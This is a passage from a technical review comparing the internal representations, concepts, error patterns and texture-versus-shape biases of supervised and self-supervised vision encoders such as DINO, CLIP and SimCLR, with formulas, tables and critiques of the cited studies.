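Comparisons across models also depend on the definition of an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. By this definition, even a model like the original DINO has outliers, although its norms have no separate high group.

### Whether the attended regions matter for recognition

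Attention weights could still be a useful clue to what an encoder relies on, though experiments are needed to show how useful. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues that a larger weight lets more of a region's content through, so removing that region should tend to change the output more. The argument is about models that generate text while attending to image tokens, but a larger weight lets more content through in any attention layer.

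Dallain and colleagues tested whether DINO's attention finds regions useful for recognition. They computed the last layer's attention maps, took the highest value across heads at each position, and selected a square of 3 × 3 patches around the peak. They then blocked out that part of the map and repeated the process to select up to ten squares. DINO and its linear classifier received only the selected patches.

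Accuracy rose much faster with these squares than with randomly placed ones, even though the selected squares overlapped more and so revealed less of the image. Choosing squares with the first layer's maps worked worse than choosing them at random. Maps from layers after the third worked nearly as well as those from the last layer, which fits Walmer and colleagues' finding that attention separates objects from the background in early layers.

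In another test, a separate ResNet-50 classified 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a single 48 × 48-pixel crop covering 2.1% of the image. It was most accurate with crops selected by DINO, followed by those selected by UNISAL, a model trained to predict where people look. Crops from the centre came third, ahead of random crops and those selected by GBVS, an older gaze model.

This is good evidence that DINO's attention finds regions with information about the class, and that a network of a different design can use that information. It is weaker evidence about what a classifier relies on when it has the whole image. Testing that would require removing only the attended region. Dallain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which masking up to half of the tokens, starting with the least attended, hardly changed accuracy. Dallain and colleagues did not try crops chosen by a supervised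 transformer's attention, so their results cannot show whether training without labels makes attention better at finding informative regions.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured reliance without using attention at all. They took images that a ViT-B/16 classified correctly and removed one of the 196 patch tokens at a time. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class with all the tokens and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, the influence of that token is

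$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Ordinary occlusion covers part of the image with a grey square, which can itself disturb the network. Removing a token avoids this problem. One of the two scores divides the largest influence of any patch outside the object's box by the largest influence of any patch inside it. If removing the most important background patch lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing the most important object patch lowers it by 0.05, the score is 2. A score above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object.

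Kang and colleagues applied this to supervised and self-supervised transformers on ImageNet. They found that the training method substantially affects how much a network relies on cues outside the object, even with the same architecture. For some classes, many images scored high with several models, and watermarks were one of the causes.

Removing one token at a time can underestimate reliance on anything that covers several patches. If a truck fills 60 patches, the network may still recognize it from any 59 of them, so each patch has little influence. But if a logo fits into a single patch, removing that patch removes the whole logo. The score could therefore exceed 1 even for a network that depends mostly on the truck. Removing the whole truck and the whole logo separately would be a fairer test.

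## Comparing internal representations and learned concepts

Heatmaps and attention maps locate things in an image. Researchers can also compare two encoders' representations, usually by checking which images in the same set each encoder represents as similar. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the twelfth number in one has no particular connection with the twelfth in the other, and the two may differ in length.

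### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used measure of this kind. Researchers run the same images through both encoders and put the representations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of images in the first encoder, and $L = YY^\top$ contains the same for the second. If $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the averages, then

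$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle}{\|HKH\|\;\|HLH\|}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of image-to-image similarities. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) notes that rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change its CKA with another representation. Neither change affects what a linear probe can read from the representation, so ignoring them makes sense. But CKA depends on the relative scale of different features. Suppose encoder A outputs 2 × object and 1 × logo, encoder B outputs 1 × object and 2 × logo, and the two features are independent and have equal variance. The CKA of A and B is 8/17, or about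 0.47, although both contain the same information.

Two encoders can also have very high CKA similarity when only one of them represents a particular concept. Suppose one encoder outputs 10 × object and 1 × logo, and another outputs only 10 × object. Their CKA is above 0.9999, yet a probe could detect the logo perfectly with the first encoder and do no better than chance with the second. CKA mostly reflects the features that vary most, and a small printed logo is unlikely to be one of them.

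### SimCLR and a supervised network layer by layer

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, used CKA to compare SimCLR with supervised training. They trained three ResNet-50s with each method on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and compared them on its 10,000 test images. A ResNet-50 has 16 main blocks, each of which adds its result to a running total. They examined what each block adds separately from the total after each addition.

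The running totals of block outputs were very similar in the two kinds of network until the last three blocks, where they diverged rapidly. The blocks' individual outputs were similar only near the start. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach similar intermediate representations by different means. However, some of the similarity may come from the first blocks, because the running total carries their output forward.

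Linear probes became more accurate with depth in both networks, even in the blocks where the representations diverged. The CKA between each layer and the class labels also rose throughout both networks, but in the last blocks it rose much faster in the supervised one. So SimCLR learned something about the classes without seeing a label, but supervised training made the representations in the last blocks match the labels more closely.

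They then made two randomly altered versions of every test image and measured the CKA between the two sets of representations. In SimCLR, CKA increased with depth, especially in the last few layers, so the alterations affected the representations less and less. In the supervised network, it fell until the last blocks and then rose slightly. Each network was tested with the alterations used in its own training, so the values are not directly comparable. But the supervised network's alterations were only crops and flips, which makes its lack of invariance more convincing.

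A linear probe usually takes its input from the end of the network, where the two methods differ most. A probe on SimCLR has less information about anything that the image alterations in SimCLR's training change, such as exact colours. The comparison does not show whether a probe on the supervised network would use that information. It also used small photographs in only ten classes and was not designed to match the networks' accuracy.

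### How the loss uses the labels

A label-trained network can also end up very close to a contrastive one. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared ordinary contrastive training with a version that uses labels only to remove images of the anchor's own class from the negatives. The loss then no longer pushes one image of a garbage truck away from another. This change affects about one negative in 1,000 when there are 1,000 equally common classes, and one in ten when there are ten.

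ResNet-50s trained with each loss, using the same initial weights, batches and image alterations, drifted apart in their weights but kept similar representations. In one example, the changes in the two networks' weights were 85.7° apart, while their representations of one class were only 27.8° apart. Similarity increased with the number of classes, which is consistent with the small share of affected negatives. Networks trained with cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss were less similar to the self-supervised network.

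Luthra and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the CKA of the two networks, but it depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$ in the contrastive loss. The difference it permits includes a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$, which is about 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and 485 million at 0.1. The bound therefore guarantees very little at low temperatures, and the experiments are better evidence. They suggest that how a loss uses labels can matter more than whether it uses them. Sharing starting weights and batches probably made the two networks more similar than encoders from different laboratories would be.

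Self-supervised methods can produce considerably different representations. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) compared three ViT-B/16s trained on ImageNet images in *Objectives Matter*. MoCo v3 and DINO, which both match views of an image, had similar representations except in the last three layers. MAE differed from both and was less accurate under a linear probe, at 67.7% compared with 76.3% for MoCo v3 and 77.8% for DINO. A convolutional network and a transformer that both learned by matching views were more alike than two transformers trained on different kinds of task. Any difference between supervised and self-supervised encoders therefore depends on the self-supervised method chosen.

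### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

Liu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of two encoders with similar accuracy. They trained a CLIP and a DINO, both ViT-B/16s, from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. Both made 20 passes through the data with the same optimizer and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions, and neither received class labels.

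The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent.

| Task | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |

The two encoders differ by 0.6 points in accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP leads by more than 20 points at identifying car models. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions, although DINO was slightly better at telling flowers apart. Web captions probably name car models more often than flower species. The amount of training data does not seem to explain the gap on cars. The original CLIP processed more than 30 times as many images in training as the original DINO, but its lead on cars is almost the same, at 19.6 points.

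To see how the representations differed, the researchers searched the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in either CLIP or DINO and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or printed text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretation of example pairs, not counts over all the pairs that met the thresholds.

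Liu and colleagues also ran two small numerical tests. For images of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. They take the second result as support for DINO's greater sensitivity to visual structure, but a difference of 0.019 is very weak evidence. The result for letters is clearer, though different letters also have different shapes. Showing the same letter in several typefaces would have helped separate sensitivity to the character from sensitivity to its shape.

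A more practical test was to connect each encoder to a language model and ask it questions about images. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5, a standard design for such systems, with either Vicuna-7B or Qwen2-7B as the language model. The questions came from 20 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
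|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the systems differed substantially only in reading text, where CLIP led by 7.5 points. This fits the logo experiment, in which CLIP's truck classifier responded to printed words. But CLIP had almost no advantage on documents and charts, which also contain text. With Qwen2, CLIP's lead in reading text shrank to 3.8 points, and it gained a 3.9-point lead on general questions. The encoders' training was the same in both cases, so the language model affected how much their differences mattered, just as a probe does.

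These results may not hold for much larger encoders. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which encoders trained on more than 2 billion images, without any text, matched CLIP on tasks that combine images and language. Captions evidently help encoders learn about text from a modest number of images, but this study and the large DINOv3 encoders show that captions aren't necessary.

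### Matching concepts between two networks

CKA gives a single number, and Liu and colleagues had to look through pairs of images to interpret the differences they found. Newer methods are meant to identify such differences more systematically. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, a method for finding concepts that one network represents and the other does not.

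RSVC works on one class at a time. It takes images that the networks assign to that class, cuts each into 16 patches and runs the patches through both networks. The activations of the first network form a table $A_1$, which the method approximates as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$$

Each of the ten rows of $W_1$ is a direction in the representation, called a concept, and $U_1$ records how strongly each patch expresses each concept. A linear regression then predicts $U_1$ from the second network's activations, $A_2$. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between the predicted and true values on new images. If the score is high, the second network contains the same information, though possibly spread over different units.

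To interpret a concept with a low score, people look at the patches that express it most strongly, those for which the prediction was too low and those for which it was too high. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 had a concept for the class "barbell" that responded to hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too low for people around gym equipment and too high for weight plates. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. The two networks had similar ImageNet accuracy (79.8% and 81.3%), but both were supervised.

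The researchers came up with the description "hands lifting a barbell" themselves. They also gave some of the pictures to ChatGPT-4o, which described them in a similar way. This helps check their wording, but it can't show that the network responds to the hands rather than, say, the angle of the arms. Other concepts were harder to name, including one that seemed related to sandy textures but had no clear pattern.

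The researchers tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18s to recognize bird species. In one training set, a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it helped identify the species. In the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it did not help. Both networks were about 34% accurate. RSVC found a concept for the square in the first network, but the second network's activations could not predict that concept (a similarity of about 0). The two networks had very similar concepts for the eider's black-and-white plumage and for water in the background.

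In this case, the networks had equal accuracy but a known difference in the features they had learned to use, and RSVC identified it correctly. However, a bright square that appears at random is much easier to isolate than most natural features. Using 20 concepts instead of ten also raised the number of dissimilar ones disproportionately, so a count of "unique" concepts means little by itself.

RSVC also tests whether a difference affects the classifier. It replaces the true values of one concept with those predicted from the other network, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the original classifier. For comparison, it does the same with values predicted from the network's own activations. If the classifier's answers change more with the other network's values, the classifier uses something about the concept that the other network lacks. Replacing unimportant concepts had almost no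 effect. For important concepts, the answers changed more often when the similarity was lower.

Kondapaneni and colleagues applied this test to DINO and MAE after fine-tuning both on bird photographs, where each reached 71.2% accuracy. The average similarity of their concepts was 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds. One concept found only in DINO responded to blue jays' tails. Most of the important concepts had counterparts in the other network, but fairly small drops in similarity changed the answers. The two encoders diverge in their later layers. Neither uses labels in pretraining, so the researchers' suggestion that this may be due to differences between supervised and self-supervised training cannot apply to that stage. The result is better evidence that two self-supervised encoders can differ at equal accuracy.

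### Finding groups of images that only one encoder keeps together

Concept methods usually illustrate a concept with the images that express it most strongly. These tend to be clear cases that both of the networks being compared handle in the same way. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares an early version of a digit classifier, which was 94% accurate, with a later one that was 98% accurate. The standard illustrations of the two versions' concepts were practically identical. The paper introduces a method, RDX, that searches directly for images that are close together in one representation and far apart in the other.

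RDX begins by ranking all the images by their distance from each image, separately in encoders A and B. If $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$ in encoder A, and $r^B_{ij}$ is its rank in encoder B, the difference is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\, \frac{r^A_{ij} - r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\, r^B_{ij})}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the result levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank gives priority to close neighbours. If an image has rank 500 in A and 600 in B, the fraction is −0.2. If it has rank 1 in A and 101 in B, the fraction is −100. Both ranks differ by 100 places, but only in the second case has a nearest neighbour in A become a distant one in B.

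The method then groups images that are much closer together in A than in B and displays a small grid from each group. Swapping the encoders gives the groups found only in B. Before running the method, researchers can linearly transform one representation to maximize its CKA similarity to the other. This removes differences that are only in scale, like the one between the encoders with 2 × object and 2 × logo.

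Kondapaneni and colleagues again began with known differences. They trained two networks on upright and upside-down digits, one with the same label for both positions and the other with separate labels. RDX correctly showed that the first network grouped upright and upside-down digits together, such as 6s, 7s and 9s, while the second grouped them separately. Two standard methods produced grids with no obvious connection to the difference in labels. In another test, they represented each bird by scores for 112 named properties. When they deleted the score for "spotted wing", RDX found a group that mixed birds with and without spotted wings.

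They then compared DINO with DINOv2 on three classes of primate from ImageNet. DINOv2 grouped tan gibbons separately from gibbons with white fur on the chin, while DINO mixed them. This suggests DINOv2 would be better at distinguishing the two kinds, but the experiment did not test that. In a comparison of two versions of CLIP on maple species, only some of the groups RDX found corresponded to differences in classification.

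RSVC and RDX could both help determine whether supervised and self-supervised encoders rely on different features, but neither paper compares a supervised encoder with a self-supervised one.

### Concepts in supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised encoders

Sparse autoencoders, which break representations down into concepts, have revealed some of the most striking differences between encoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained one on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images and another on DINOv2's. The one for CLIP had 24,576 concepts, which they call features.

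One CLIP feature responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The researchers called it a "Brazil" feature. They searched DINOv2 for an equivalent and found a feature that also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but among ImageNet images it responded most strongly to lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and no single DINOv2 feature responded reliably to all of them.

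Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions teach an encoder cultural and abstract concepts that images alone do not. Their examples fit this, since captions often name places and events. But Stevens and colleagues found the features by inspecting pictures, and failing to find an equivalent in DINOv2 is weak evidence that it lacks the information. DINOv2 might spread "Brazil" over several features, and a linear probe could then still recover it. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so captions may not be the only cause of the difference.

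Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided having to match features afterwards. They trained one autoencoder with a shared set of concepts for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. At each step, the method picks one encoder at random, converts its activations into a few active concepts, and uses those concepts to reconstruct the activations of all three encoders. If $A^{(j)}$ contains the activations of encoder $j$, $Z$ the concept values and $D^{(j)}$ the directions for encoder $j$, the loss is

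$$\sum_j \|A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\|$$

All three encoders shared concepts for colours, simple shapes, object parts, whole objects, and the difference between foreground and background. The more widely shared concepts also tended to be more important. Some concepts were specific to one encoder, such as DINOv2's concepts for depth and geometry and some of SigLIP's for text.

This is one of the few concept comparisons that includes an encoder trained on class labels, and it gives more support to similarity than to difference. But the method favours that result, because a concept that exists in only one encoder does little to reconstruct the other two, so training is less likely to learn it. The inspection of CLIP and DINOv2 has the opposite bias, because researchers looking for contrasts will naturally report the clearest ones. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*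 (2026) addresses this kind of bias with artificial data in which the researchers know which factors are shared and which belong to only one representation, then compares the same three types of encoder.

### Switching concepts off

Changing a concept inside an encoder can show whether a classifier uses that concept. Stevens and colleagues used an autoencoder to convert the activations into features, changed one feature and converted the result back. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so they also added back what it had missed to ensure that any change in the output came from the feature they had changed.

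Reducing a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed a classifier's answer for a picture of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 caused a classifier that labels each part of an image to replace "sand" with "earth, ground" and "water", while its other labels stayed almost the same. These tests support the features' names and the claim that the classifiers used them. They do not test the difference between CLIP and DINOv2, which would require suppressing the same property in both encoders and comparing the effects on the same task.

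Chen, Li and Peng (2026) compared CLIP, DINO and a supervised vision transformer more systematically in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a transcoder for each model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. Its learned weights show how strongly a concept in one layer feeds a concept in a later layer. Chen and colleagues multiplied each weight by how often the two concepts are active together, and used the results to draw a network of concepts, which they call a circuit.

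CLIP's strongest connections were between its deep layers, and DINO's were between its shallow and middle layers. In the supervised transformer, the strongest connections were between neighbouring layers, and a "cat" concept appeared by layer 8. The researchers conclude that CLIP relies on high-level concepts and DINO on colours and textures. This conclusion also depends on someone looking at pictures to decide what each concept means, because the positions of the connections don't show that.

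Chen and colleagues tested the circuits on 50 ImageNet classes. For each class, they set the ten most strongly connected concepts to their average values, then did the same with randomly chosen concepts. The table gives the classification accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Top ten concepts off | Random concepts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 22 | 66 |
| Supervised | 70 | 44 | 66 |
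| DINO | 76 | 62 | 73 |

The selected concepts clearly mattered to all three classifiers. Accuracy dropped by 38 points for CLIP, 26 for the supervised transformer and 14 for DINO. DINO may spread the relevant information over more concepts, or its transcoder may have missed more of it. The three encoders also started from quite different accuracies. Transcoders reproduce the fully connected layers and capture attention only indirectly. When Shekhar and colleagues compared MoCo v3 with MAE, the attention and normalization layers differed much more than the fully connected ones. Circuits built from transcoders could therefore miss some of the main differences between encoders.

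The clearest evidence of reliance in this study comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A linear probe on CLIP correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues kept the concepts that were active on both backgrounds, which presumably described the birds, and switched off those specific to one background. Accuracy rose to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell slightly, to 95%, on landbirds on land. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active concepts instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. The probe had evidently relied on the background concepts. The researchers did not repeat this test with DINO or the supervised transformer, so the result does not show whether probes on those encoders would rely less on the background.

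## Behavioural tests of errors, texture and shape

Researchers can also infer what an encoder relies on without examining its internals, by testing a classifier on specially chosen images. Such tests provide the strongest evidence that supervised and self-supervised encoders work alike. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive encoders with 24 supervised networks on 15 sets of altered images, including noisy photographs, line drawings and silhouettes. Contrastive and supervised networks made errors on the same images about as often as networks of the same kind did, and most networks of both kinds classified images by texture more often than by shape.

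The contrastive encoders were MoCo, MoCo v2, InfoMin, PIRL, InsDis and three widths of SimCLR, all based on ResNet-50. Each fed its features to a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The supervised networks ranged from AlexNet, an old design with about 57% ImageNet accuracy, to much more accurate ones. The study therefore compares two groups with overlapping accuracies, not pairs of equally accurate encoders.

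On most kinds of distortion, the contrastive encoders lost accuracy much as the supervised networks did. SimCLR was the exception and did clearly better on noisy images, low-contrast images and images that keep only fine detail. Under heavy noise, the networks tended to give most images the same label. That label was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for InsDis, MoCo v2 and the widest SimCLR.

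### Error consistency

Two accurate classifiers agree on many images by chance, so a count of shared errors means little without a baseline. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate how often two classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent:

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images on which they really are both right or both wrong, their error consistency is

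$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

It is 1 if they make errors on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if their errors overlap less than that.

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 82% of the images, κ is 0, as it is for the shape and logo classifiers A and B. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In that case, both are right on 85% of the images, both are wrong on 5%, and only one is right on the remaining 10%.

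*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple interpretation of κ for two classifiers with equal accuracy. For example, κ would be 0.44 if the second classifier copied 44% of its right and wrong answers from the first and produced the rest independently.

A difference in accuracy alone can make κ low, because it lowers the maximum κ that two classifiers can reach. For example, a classifier that is 90% accurate and one that is 70% accurate can agree on at most 80% of images, which happens when the better classifier is right wherever the other one is. Their expected agreement is 66%, so κ cannot exceed 0.41.

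Geirhos and colleagues measured κ on line drawings, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture. The average κ between people was 0.32. The networks were much more consistent with each other than with people, and κ was as high between a contrastive and a supervised network as between two networks of the same type. *Beyond accuracy* had found average values between 0.48 and 0.67 for pairs of supervised networks on such images.

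These values are fairly uncertain. There are only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, and in simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for one pair of classifiers can span 0.2 even with 400 images. When they reanalysed two popular benchmarks, the difference between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant. The tests could easily have missed a modest effect of labels on the networks' errors.

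### Images that are hard for every classifier

Two classifiers can have a high κ while using different features, because some images are hard whichever feature a classifier uses. Suppose classifier A uses shape and classifier B uses the logo, and both features are clear in 80 of 100 photographs. The other 20 are so dark that both classifiers guess, and each is right half the time. Both are 90% accurate, and they agree on the 80 clear images and about 10 of the dark ones. Their κ is 0.44 over all 100 images, even though they use different features, but 0 over the dark images alone.

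In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found something similar in ImageNet. They trained versions of ResNet-18 with different initial weights, data orders, optimizers and other settings, along with some other architectures. Accuracies ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%, and κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to a different architecture lowered κ no more than allowing small random differences in the hardware's calculations did.

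Meding and colleagues then compared 11 very different networks, including SimCLR, CLIP, a supervised vision transformer and a network that sees only small patches. Of the ImageNet test images, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that all the networks or all but one classified them correctly, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that all or all but one got them wrong. When the researchers removed both groups, κ fell sharply and came close to zero for many pairs. Removing images on which nearly all the networks agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but Meding and colleagues point out that any two networks could still have agreed on the remaining images, and many pairs did not.

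When people were shown one image that was trivial for networks and one that was impossible, they picked the easier one 81% of the time. This suggests that much of the shared error comes from the images themselves, for example because an object is small or partly hidden.

*Beyond accuracy* uses the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. It therefore treats similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. The 2020 comparison makes a stronger claim, calling shared errors "an indicator for highly similar strategies".

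In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) matched accuracy more closely and found larger differences. They mostly used networks with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. They compared each network with a supervised ResNet-50 and measured the share of images that only one of the two classified correctly. This share was smallest for copies with new initial weights. It rose as they changed the training settings, the architecture, the training task and the dataset, in that order.

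The change of training task is the most relevant step here, because it compares SimCLR with a supervised network trained on the same photographs. But that category contained only two models, and SimCLR was the only self-supervised one. The largest differences involved encoders such as CLIP and ALIGN, which learned from captions and from different images. CLIP did better on man-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on natural ones. Combining the ResNet-50 (76.5%) with ALIGN (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%, so each must have recognized many images that the other did not.

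Shared training data may explain why the contrastive and supervised networks made such similar errors. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suggest in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. They report that a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same images make much more consistent errors than two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it with altered textures. The contrastive encoders in the 2020 study were trained on ImageNet's photographs, and their linear classifiers were trained with its labels. Those classifiers may have used the features that best predict ImageNet's classes, even if the encoders also represented others.

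Differences between newer encoders also depend heavily on the image. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer by finding each image's 50 nearest neighbours in each representation. The share of neighbours the encoders had in common varied widely between images, and a small network could partly predict it from one encoder's representation alone, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75. An average over a test set, whether of κ or of neighbours in common, does not show this variation.

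### Texture against shape

To find out which features an encoder relies on, researchers need images in which different features indicate different classes. The best-known test, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), uses a neural network to repaint one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The standard set has 1,280 images in 16 classes, of which 1,200 have conflicting shape and texture.

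The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either feature:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

In the original test, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 17.2% for the supervised network VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues found that most contrastive encoders also strongly preferred texture. The three SimCLR encoders chose texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of cases, much less often than most other contrastive encoders, but the supervised Inception-V3 did so in 60.7%. SimCLR was therefore within the range of supervised networks, even though it was trained without labels.

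In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a supervised ResNet-50 with SimCLR's cropping, colour distortion and blurring to separate the effect of the training task from that of the image alterations. The table gives percentages for this network, SimCLR, an ordinary supervised network and three other self-supervised methods. Rotation training teaches a network to tell which way up an image is, Exemplar training matches altered copies of an image, and BigBiGAN learns alongside a network that generates images.

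| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 | 75.8 |
| Supervised, SimCLR's alterations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 | 76.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 69.2 |
| Rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 55.4 |
| Exemplar | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14.4 | 41.8 |

SimCLR's higher shape bias compared with the ordinary supervised network seems to come from its alterations and the rest of its training schedule rather than its task. Changing these while keeping the labels raised the shape bias by 18.5 points, and replacing the labels with SimCLR's task then lowered it by 3.4 points. The follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues came to the same conclusion about SimCLR's resistance to noise and low contrast, because supervised networks trained with the same alterations were just as resistant.

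The shape bias also leaves out images on which the classifier gave neither the shape nor the texture answer. These made up 53% of the images for SimCLR's classifier and 38% for the ordinary supervised network. SimCLR's higher bias came more from fewer texture answers (down 18.8 points) than from more shape answers (up 3.8 points).

Hermann and colleagues also varied the image alterations one at a time in supervised training. Random crops often cut an object's outline but leave patches of its texture intact. Replacing them with central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Adding colour distortion and blur to random crops raised the bias to 30.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.8%. The two networks trained with random crops therefore had similar accuracy but different shape biases, and labels cannot explain the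 difference because both networks were trained with them.

Adding noise, larger crops, stronger alterations and longer training brought the shape bias to 62.2% and accuracy to 71.1%. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), training and testing a ResNet-50 with a kind of noise used in image generators raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. These changes are far larger than the 3.4-point difference between SimCLR and its matched supervised network.

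*Comparison of Supervised and Self-Supervised Deep Representations Trained on Histological Images* (2022) reported a different result for models trained for the Gleason score, which grades prostate cancer by the appearance of the tissue. The self-supervised models were more sensitive to changes in contrast and texture, while the supervised ones encoded more information about shape. The Gleason score depends partly on the form of the glands, so training on the labels may have led the supervised models to represent shape. The comparison can therefore come out differently on medical images, but this result is too narrow to support a general rule that labels favour shape.

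### What the texture test measures

The repainting gives texture an advantage in the test images because it spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced the background with white and then gradually restored the texture. The more texture the background contained, the more often a ResNet-50 chose the texture answer. The size of a network's texture bias therefore depends partly on the test images.

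Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise two further objections. The repainted images carry over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may be based on colour or outline instead. The people in the original study answered by clicking icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The second objection affects comparisons between networks and people, but not between supervised and self-supervised encoders.

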